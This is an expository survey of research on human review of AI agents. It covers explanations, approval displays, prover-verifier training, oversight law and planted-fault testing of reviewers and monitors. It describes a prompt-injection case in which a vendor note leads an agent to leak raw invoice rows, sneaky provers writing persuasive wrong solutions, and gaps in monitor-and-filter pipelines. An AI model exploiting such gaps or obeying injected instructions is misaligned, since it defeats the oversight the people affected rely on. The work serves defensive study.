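If Bainbridge is right, people who rely on a system for long enough will lose the knowledge they need to check it. Mitchell and colleagues collect research and commentary that suggest this happens, using terms such as "deskilling", "intuition rust" and "cognitive debt". Much of it concerns critical thinking in general or people's reports about themselves. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but connectivity isn't a measure of how well people find faults.

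The most direct evidence comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

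A drop of that size would matter to patients, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the kinds of patients examined without AI may have changed once doctors could choose whether to use it. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the system pointing things out, and that habit could be reversed much faster than a loss of skill.

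The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes. The two are probably related, since a doctor who overlooks an adenoma when working alone may not notice one that the AI has missed. But reviewing is partly a separate skill. A person who stops writing code and spends every day reading an agent's might become worse at writing it and better at recognising the agent's typical errors. None of these studies followed agent reviewers for long enough to find out.

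Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors judge each case before they see the AI's answer could help preserve their skills, even though it did not improve their decisions in the experiment. Nobody has yet shown that it works, and it would take more time and do little for people who never had the skill. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI while learning a task may never develop the knowledge they would need to step in, and a before-and-after comparison like the one in Poland would not detect this.

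## When a readable record improves detection

In the last section, checking a refund cost the shop's owner 50 cents of time and prevented an average loss of 30 cents, so it wasn't worth doing. If the record puts each order's charges and earlier refunds on one line, next to the proposed refund, the owner can check that line in ten seconds. That costs about 8 cents, so checking becomes worthwhile.

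A well-written paragraph justifying the refunds would not have this effect, because the owner would still have to look up the payments and might feel less need to do so.

Several researchers have arrived at a hypothesis that covers both cases. A readable record helps people catch faults when checking a claim against it takes less effort than redoing the task. Otherwise, it mainly persuades them that the claim is right. Even a check that takes less effort than redoing the task may not be worthwhile, because people can also accept the claim unchecked. If wrong refunds were ten times rarer, a check would prevent an average loss of 3 cents, which wouldn't justify even ten seconds of checking.

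Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which an AI system recommends an answer to a single question. Many of these experiments predate today's agents.

### Understanding a model without noticing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people also saw how the model worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

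One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, although someone with one bedroom has little use for them. People who could see the figure for bathrooms had the evidence they needed to spot the problem, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't see that figure. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

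Transparency did help people understand the model. Those who saw a simple model with two visible factors were best at guessing what it would predict. But people can understand exactly how a model calculates a price and still not notice that the price is clearly wrong.

The researchers suspected that the model's figures drew attention away from the apartment. In their fourth experiment, they told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and transparency no longer did any detectable harm. The harm was also absent in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they saw the model. That experiment differed from the earlier ones in other ways too, so making an estimate first may not be the reason.

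The participants were online workers pricing apartments, which is very different from reviewing an agent. But if a two-factor formula can distract people from an unusual apartment, many screens of tool calls can probably do the same when an agent issues an unusual refund.

### Explanations that persuade whether or not they are right

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. In those studies, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

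Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

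On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall averages don't show this difference. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

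The logic questions may explain why people found it hard to resist a wrong explanation. For every wrong option, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument in the same tone and about the same length as the explanation of the right one. Judging whether such an argument is sound takes about as much work as answering the question, so the argument doesn't make checking easier.

One possible remedy is to show people the case for more than one answer, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. When the AI was unsure, Bansal and colleagues also explained its second choice. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Recchia and colleagues later gave people a language model's arguments for both possible answers to a question. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments made people more accurate when the model's own answer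 was wrong, but the study found no evidence that people working with the model did better than the model alone.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) directly tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects overreliance. Participants picked which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it recommended, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could find the mistake.

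The highlighted path made no difference on easy mazes (10 squares by 10), which people could solve about as easily as they could check the path. It made no detectable difference on medium mazes either, although the researchers had expected it to. On the hardest mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers.

The format of the path also mattered. Some people got it as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the highlighted path but helped no more than having no path, since readers had to trace the route themselves. An agent's log has a similar drawback when a reviewer must match a file name on one screen with a file name twenty screens earlier.

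People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

The most effective display turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer, but each faced only about three wrong answers, so the true rate of accepting them could still be several percent. More fundamentally, software that can colour the path this way could simply reject it. Pointing to a suspicious detail is more useful when software can find something odd but can't tell whether it's wrong, as with the three bathrooms or a second refund to the same customer.

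Generalising from results like these, Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to the solution of a mathematical problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it can take an enormous number of attempts to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

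A reader can also check a path through a maze by following it. But when an AI highlights "delicious" in a beer review, a reader who confirms that the word is there must still decide whether the review is positive overall.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, people could use the explanation to verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed such a gain from an explanation. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement. One of the five comes from the 2022 work that Recchia and colleagues later questioned.

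On this view, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to the AI's actual reasoning if reviewers only need to judge the result. A maze path is right or wrong however the AI found it, and reviewers can check a payment without trusting the agent's reasoning. This doesn't help reviewers who need to know why the agent acted.

Some checks can show that an argument is wrong without showing that its conclusion is wrong. If a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another route may lead to the same exit. Similarly, a bad argument for a refund doesn't prove that the customer isn't owed one.

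### Later work on evidence and explanations

Experiments with language models have mostly supported the distinction between evidence and explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. Some also saw relevant passages from the document, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help made checking faster without making it less accurate. But people with explanations relied on the AI more than people who had only the document, while people with passages relied on it less.

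*Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an earlier study with a similar pattern, in which explanations increased reliance while sources helped people reject wrong answers. Explanations and sources both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, so even good evidence may lead people to stop inquiring early. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, includes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues that also suggests accessible evidence is central. Participants found explanations useful too, especially when the model was right or highly certain.

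People can rely less on an AI system without getting better at identifying its mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) notes that several measures have made people accept fewer wrong answers without making them better at deciding when to rely on the system. It proposes judging a justification by whether it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, an ability measured by d'.

### Four displays for the same approval

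Hossain and colleagues, whose results with a conventional approval prompt appeared earlier, ran the most direct test with AI agents. They designed it around violations that cannot be seen in any single action.

In the earlier invoice example, the user tells the agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only", but an attacker has hidden instructions in a vendor's note. The agent follows the attacker's instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable. The request breaks the user's rule only because of the raw rows the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

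The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four displays, 20 to each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, and half of each volunteer's decisions were about unsafe requests.

- **Bare prompt:** a short description of the action.
- **Detailed prompt:** the description plus the exact details of the tool call.
- **Chronological log:** all of that, plus the user's original instructions and a full list of earlier events in order.
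- **Consequence summary:** the same facts as the log, with the relevant events joined in a statement above the buttons, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

The consequence summary described what would happen, and reviewers could open the events it was based on. They had to decide for themselves whether that outcome broke the user's rule.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | d' | Criterion | Median time |
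|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

Hossain and colleagues don't report d' or the criterion, but both can be calculated from their counts. With more help, people became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. They also needed less evidence to object, so they turned down more safe requests too.

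The catch rate rose from 45% with the bare prompt to 76% with the consequence summary. The d' of people using the summary implies that they would have caught about 65% if they had refused safe requests only as often as people with the bare prompt did. By this estimate, better discrimination accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement and greater caution for the rest.

The rise in d' is less certain than the fall in unsafe approvals. If we treat all the decisions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase from the bare prompt to the summary runs from about zero to 1.1. The real uncertainty is larger because each person made 12 of the decisions.

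Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by a further 8.3 percentage points, from 39 out of 120 with the log to 29 out of 120 with a summary that organised the same facts. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate this further drop at 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. Organising the facts may therefore have had no effect on unsafe approvals.

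People decided about five seconds faster with the summary than with the log, as the cost-of-checking hypothesis would predict. The hypothesis can also explain why people caught more with the log than with the bare prompt, even though they took more than twice as long. The bare prompt gave them no way to check where the file had come from, so they would have had to investigate for themselves, which would have taken much longer than reading the log.

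Organising the facts into a summary did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too compressed when data passes through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation may work better. With only 30 decisions per display, the results justify testing those alternatives but don't prove that summaries fail on long chains.

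Another limitation is that half the requests were unsafe. If only one in 1,000 were unsafe and people still refused 14% of safe requests, they would refuse about 190 safe requests for every unsafe one they stopped. The volunteers were also unpaid, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

The consequence summary depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. In the human experiment, the summary's statements were always correct. In a separate test on 120 violations, the software detected 107, reported insufficient evidence for six and missed seven. A reviewer who trusts a summary that leaves out the raw invoices may do worse than one who reads the log. Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries to test whether people notice the errors.

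They also tested the software without a reviewer, letting it block actions on its own. With one agent, runs that ended in an unsafe action fell from 52 of 120 to 6, while legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. The scenarios and conditions differed from those in the experiment with people, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest saving human attention for cases the software can't settle.

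### Training models to write checkable solutions

A different approach is to change what the model writes. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a side effect of ordinary training. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. OpenAI, the researchers' employer, reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less heavily optimised ones.

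To prevent this, the researchers trained two models against each other. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In its helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, scores highly, and in its sneaky role, for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The researchers then retrain the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeat the process. As the verifier gets better at detecting wrong solutions, the helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can identify as correct.

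Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution a sneaky prover can produce (soundness). For a human reviewer, these would correspond to a false alarm rate of 0% and a catch rate of 100%.

A sneaky solution from late in training shows the kind of error a reviewer might face. The problem was to split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet between two people, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The solution added up the rooms correctly, but gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 and rounded up to four gallons. The remaining steps followed correctly from that mistake, so it concluded that each person owed $100. The correct quotient is about 2.9, so three gallons are enough and each person owes $75.

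The researchers tested whether the training also helped people by giving 75 paid reviewers up to 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, while the trained model solved many more problems. The method therefore kept solutions legible as the model improved, but didn't make them easier to judge than at the start.

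The trained model still solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

Their finding that people had more trouble with later sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could explain the decline, as the researchers acknowledge. The whole project also used school mathematics problems with known answers, while many tasks that people give to agents have no answer key to train on.

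Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve a problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). Their solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the rewritten solutions on 56.9%, so making the solutions readable barely reduced accuracy. A model they trained with the older method reached only 22.3%, though they note that it could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its score.

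Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Even if they do, the method suits mathematics better than agents' records, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who rewrites it, while a polished, coherent account of the shop's refunds can still leave out the one on 28 March.

### Conditions for a useful record

The experiments suggest that a readable record is likely to improve detection under five conditions. None of the five is supported by an experiment that varied only that condition in reviews of agents' work.

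| Condition | Support from experiments with people |
|---|---|
| The evidence comes from outside the agent's own account | Inferred |
| The reviewer sees a stated requirement to check against | Partly tested, together with other changes |
| Missing evidence appears as missing | Inferred, with some indirect support |
| The reviewer has few decisions to make | Inferred from research on attention and alarms |
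| The reviewer is able to judge the evidence | Partly tested, by comparing different people |

For the refunds, outside evidence would be the payment company's list of charges and refunds, not the agent's statement that it "confirmed" a double charge. Hossain and colleagues took the facts in their displays from a trusted recorder, so they didn't compare outside evidence with an agent's account. The argument for outside evidence is mainly logical, since nobody can expose a false statement by reading it more carefully.

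The benefit of stating a requirement is hard to isolate. The chronological log added both the user's instructions and the history of events, so either could have caused the drop in unsafe approvals from 43.3% to 32.5%. When Hossain and colleagues removed the user's rule from their tracking software, it detected 30 of 80 multi-step violations instead of 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120. People should have the same difficulty, because sending raw invoices to an auditor is wrong only if the user has ruled it out. A failed software test helps in a similar way, by identifying a requirement that the code doesn't meet.

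A record that shows missing evidence might include the line "Earlier refunds: not checked". Without that line, the reviewer has to realise that the agent should have checked. Missing steps were the errors that readers in Park and colleagues' study noticed least. In one version of the maze experiment, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. The 16 people who saw this accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no path, but not clearly fewer than those who saw the whole path. Marking gaps also has a drawback. When the tracking software had incomplete data, blocking every uncertain action cut the completion of legitimate tasks to 77%. If half the lines in a record are marked "not checked", people will probably start to ignore them.

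The number of decisions matters because good evidence takes time to read. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made 12 decisions in sessions of about 20 minutes. With the consequence summary, the median decision took 33 seconds. At that rate, a coding task with 30 approval prompts would take about 17 minutes to review, compared with about 8 minutes with the bare prompt. Nobody has tested whether people would still read the summaries after several hundred of them. Until somebody does, it makes sense to use them for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

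Evidence about reviewers' ability comes from comparing people; advanced programmers, for example, fixed far more silent defects than beginners. No experiment has shown experts and novices the same agent's record in several displays. If ability matters as much as it seems to, the best display will depend on who reads it. A shop owner may be unable to judge the script that issues refunds, but could easily judge a line such as "Order 1260: charged $90 twice, refunded $90 on 28 March, proposed refund $90."

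## False assurance and how to test for it

A shop that knows its refund agent makes mistakes might limit it to refunds of $50. Once an employee has to approve every refund, the owner may feel safe raising the limit to $500. Suppose wrong refunds stay equally common but become ten times as large. If the employee catches half of them, the shop loses five times as much as it did with the lower limit and no reviewer. The employee would have to catch 90% to bring losses back to their original level.

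The owner has false assurance, which is confidence, unsupported by a catch rate, that reviewers would catch faults. The employee may be very good, but the owner can't know that without measuring the rate. False assurance does the most damage when held by people who never see the record, such as managers and regulators, because they decide how much the agent may do.

### How a duty to review can backfire

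Laws can encourage the owner's mistake on a large scale. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a rule a company can satisfy by paying somebody to click "approve". Others insist that officials keep the discretion to overrule the machine. The strictest call for "meaningful" human oversight, but none of them define it. Green concluded from the research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

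Green argues that ineffective review does harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

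Green replies that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and that it then has to be accurate. Judges would need to know when to trust the score even if, as the court could argue, it affected only a few close cases and decided none of them alone. Green cites evidence that judges often overrule such scores in ways that make outcomes harsher and less fair.

Required review also gives an organisation somebody to blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it. The chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but the people who chose the system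 determined how many wrong matches officers would have to catch.

A reviewer can also weaken other safeguards by making them seem unnecessary. Suppose a software fix would prevent 80% of wrong refunds, and a reviewer catches 40%. With both, 12% get through. If the shop skips the fix because it has a reviewer, 60% get through, three times as many as with the fix alone. Green's survey covers policy documents, so it can't show how often organisations make this trade. Most of the research it draws on concerns tools that make a single prediction, not agents. Some of that research is more favourable to reviewers. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

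Green's proposal, which doesn't call for removing the reviewers, would require an agency to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public approved.

### What the EU will require, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific than most of the policies Green surveyed. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, and override or reverse it. It also requires them to stay alert to automation bias, which it mentions by name, but it sets no minimum rate for catching errors.

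Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment that came into force in July moved the high-risk duties for those uses to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, says the duties are delayed by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Out-Law's *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the affected duties. Even then, an agent that edits code or issues refunds will probably fall outside the high-risk categories unless a company uses it for one of the listed purposes.

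Knowing about automation bias only partly protects people from it. The students whom Skitka taught about the bias still followed 43% of their computer aid's wrong instructions.

Some European and British guidance that Green reviewed uses a behavioural test instead, treating an algorithm's decisions as fully automated if people agree with them too often. This would expose someone who approves everything, but a reviewer could pass by rejecting every tenth case unread. A careful reviewer of a very accurate system could fail because there is little to reject. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest measuring the quality of people's overrides and how often they escalate cases and report near misses. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for review that only appears to provide control.

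### Whether to fix human review or rely on it less

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents wear down the abilities that reviewers need. Their most novel argument is about training, where developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are harder to review critically. Future users will then approve even more. They present this loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it. To test for it, they propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident and easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

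They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The reply is reasonable, but people may be more able to adapt than it implies. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed many more of the silent defects after they saw the results of their earlier work. Adaptation seems to depend on people learning what they missed, and they rarely learn this in ordinary use of an agent.

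Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better displays will solve the problem, but point out that no display can help a reviewer who is exhausted or unqualified. They would separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval, and drop productivity targets that make careful checking a disadvantage. For example, an employee who has to process 200 refunds by noon has a reason to approve them whatever the screen shows.

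Passi and Singh's July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, *The Oversight Fallacy*, reaches similar conclusions from fieldwork in a biology laboratory. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know how an agent can fail, see what it is doing and have real control over it. Developers tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts because those are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Without that account, users risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Passi co-wrote both papers, so their conclusions aren't independent.

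Neither paper calls for agents to work without human oversight, and Passi and Singh say it will always be necessary. The papers disagree with developers who are removing routine approvals. Anthropic thinks an automated check and fewer interruptions protect most users better, while Mitchell and colleagues want more interruptions at carefully chosen points. Which is better depends on how many faults people would catch, given the time, skill and information that Mitchell and colleagues want them to have, and on how many of those faults software would miss.

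### Failures that people noticed

People sometimes catch failures that nobody thought to test for. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 hidden failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu owns and operates. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest, and had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automated checks. About 70% of the failures were found when a person read what the assistant had sent and noticed something odd, such as a shallow digest or a missing analysis.

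In one case, error messages leaked into the material for a nightly report, and the model turned them into a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI platform Hugging Face. The automated checks detected no problem because each part of the system had worked as designed.

The 70% leaves out failures that nobody has found, so it isn't a catch rate. Wu also included only failures that automated checks had missed at first, which was bound to make the checks look bad. People weren't quick to find the failures, which stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. Still, the automated checks could only detect problems that somebody had anticipated. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them, but that the checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring. In this system, people were better than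 software at discovering new kinds of failure but worse at preventing repeats of known ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also credits a human reviewer with refusing a harmful code change from an AI agent. However, its *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

Reviewers can miss a mistake if they read only the result, as Passi and Singh found in the biology laboratory. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's accuracy test. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they looked at how the agent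 had produced the answer.

### Planting known faults

Stories like these can't provide a catch rate, because nobody knows how many similar faults people missed. A company can measure the rate by planting known, harmless errors in ordinary work and counting how many of them the reviewers flag.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes that banks test reviewers by occasionally showing them a wrong proposal, which software would intercept if they approved it. The bank would also record how long people take to approve, and how often they edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the records show that people approve by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, even if its settings require a person to approve every important action. This would directly address false assurance, because the bank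 could no longer cite its approval requirement as proof that people control the agent.

The shop could plant a fault by proposing a refund on an order it has already refunded. If the employee approves it, the software holds the payment. Whether or not the employee catches the fault, they should learn the result soon afterwards, and the shop should remove the false entry so that nobody acts on it later. Testers should also count how often the same reviewers reject sound proposals, which gives the false alarm rate.

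Where the faults are planted also matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compiles Anthropic's figures on its internal agents. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, and after further automated filtering, people read about 50 of them. Planting a fault among those 50 would test only the reviewers, while planting it in an agent's original work would also test whether the monitors flag it and the filters pass it on.

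If the filters chose flagged records at random, a fault that the monitors had flagged would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The filters are presumably much better than random, but only a test of the whole process can show how much better. Pistillo and colleagues propose such a test, including the human reviewers, and say that no company has run one on its reviewers, or at least that none has shared the results.

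Planting faults also makes faults more common, which tends to raise the catch rate. Suppose one step in 10,000 is faulty and a reviewer checks 500 steps a week. The reviewer would normally encounter a fault about every 20 weeks. Planting one fault a week makes faults about 21 times as common. If the tester planted faults only at the natural rate, collecting 20 results from this reviewer would take nearly eight years.

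A company with 400 reviewers could collect the same 20 results in a week, but it would learn only how the group performs. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was similar, since each tester encountered only one dangerous command. The alternative is to plant faults permanently. The higher fault rate then becomes part of the job, so the measured catch rate reflects real working conditions.

### Fake weapons in airport baggage

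Airport security has the longest-running programme of planted faults. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to some of the images of real passengers' bags. The software records whether screeners spot the fakes, and screeners regularly get feedback on their results. Many countries require the system. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few fakes to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

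The system is meant to improve detection as well as measure it. It makes threats appear more often and gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the fake threats on average.

That figure depends on the fakes looking real. The researchers had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 images, and judged from the ratings that 34% of the airport's fakes contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for fakes on loose items in a tray and 8% for fakes in bags. Screeners might learn to look for badly pasted images instead of weapons.

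The numbers limit how much this could have inflated the result. Even if screeners caught every one of the unrealistic fakes, they must have caught

(0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66 ≈ 82%

of the rest. Real weapons may be better hidden than any of the fakes, so the true figure for smugglers could still be lower.

Airport screeners are trained specialists who expect to see a fake at any time, so 88% is too much to expect from someone approving commands between other tasks. A gun also has a recognisable shape, whereas a reviewer can't tell that a $90 refund is wrong without knowing that the shop has already paid it. But the same method would work for testing people who review an AI system's decisions. A command to erase the disk in the middle of a request to change a font is the equivalent of the gun on the purse. Testers could make the faults they insert more realistic by copying real incidents, including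 ones that are visible only in the record, like the mistake with the fruit flies.

Automated safeguards need to be tested the same way. Wu broke parts of the personal assistant to see whether each check would fail. One kept passing, which led to the discovery that 67 checks had been running empty code for months and so could never have failed.

### Signs that nobody read the record

Review time is easier to measure than a catch rate, and it can show that a reviewer had too little time for a proper review. Passi and Singh describe a run in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about 30 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. A reviewer who approved the answer after two minutes can't have read the whole log, though they may have gone straight to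 the part that mattered.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Long review times are less informative, because a reviewer can leave a record open while doing something else.

Companies can also learn from real faults. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers record defects in AI-generated work, along with whether a person reviewed the work, how serious each defect was and how long it took to find. If people review the riskiest work most carefully, reviewed work could contain more defects than unreviewed work even though the review helped. Reviewing a random share of the work would make the comparison fair. Defects that nobody finds would still be missing from the records, so planted faults are useful too.

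All of these measurements involve observing employees. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to evaluate individual workers, and that people will start working to score well on the measures. If managers reward rejections, for instance, reviewers will reject more work that is sound.

Small tests are also unfair to individuals, because chance has a large effect on their scores. Suppose a reviewer catches 17 of 20 planted faults, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%, so the reviewer might miss more than a third of faults or almost none. If the reviewer catches 170 of 200, the interval narrows to about 79% to 90%.

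If the company retrains anyone who catches fewer than 16 out of 20 faults, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 85% would fall short about 17% of the time by chance. It would be safer to use a 20-fault test to look for very poor performance, and to pool results across reviewers before deciding how far to trust the process.

### What people add to an automated check

Many companies already have software that checks an agent's actions. For them, the useful measure is how many faults reviewers catch that the software misses. A reviewer with a high catch rate adds nothing if the software already stops all the same faults, so a reviewer with a low rate could be more valuable if they catch different ones.

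Anthropic reported enough detail to work this out for its 1,053 paid testers. The table sorts the dangerous commands by how the testers and the automated check handled them.

| | Testers blocked it | Testers approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Letting either a tester or the check block a command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Human approval therefore added about half a percentage point.

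The testers' low catch rate explains most of this, but not all. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught only 6. The most likely reason is that some commands looked harmless, so both the testers and the check missed them. If every command were different, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so one or two that nearly everyone missed could account for much of the gap.

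This overlap would matter more with better reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of dangerous commands overall. If their mistakes were unrelated to the check's, the two together would stop about 95.6%. But if the reviewers did as much worse on the commands the check missed as Anthropic's testers did, they would catch only about 23% of those commands, and the total would fall to 91.5%. A company that measured the reviewers and the check separately and assumed their mistakes were unrelated would expect 4.4% of dangerous commands to get through, but the real figure would be 8.5%.

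The half a point is what typical users add when they approve every command. Experts who review a few selected cases might add more. They could spend minutes on each case instead of seconds, and a larger share of their cases would contain faults, so they would have more reason to look. They may also have information the software lacks, such as which server holds the only copy of the customer records.

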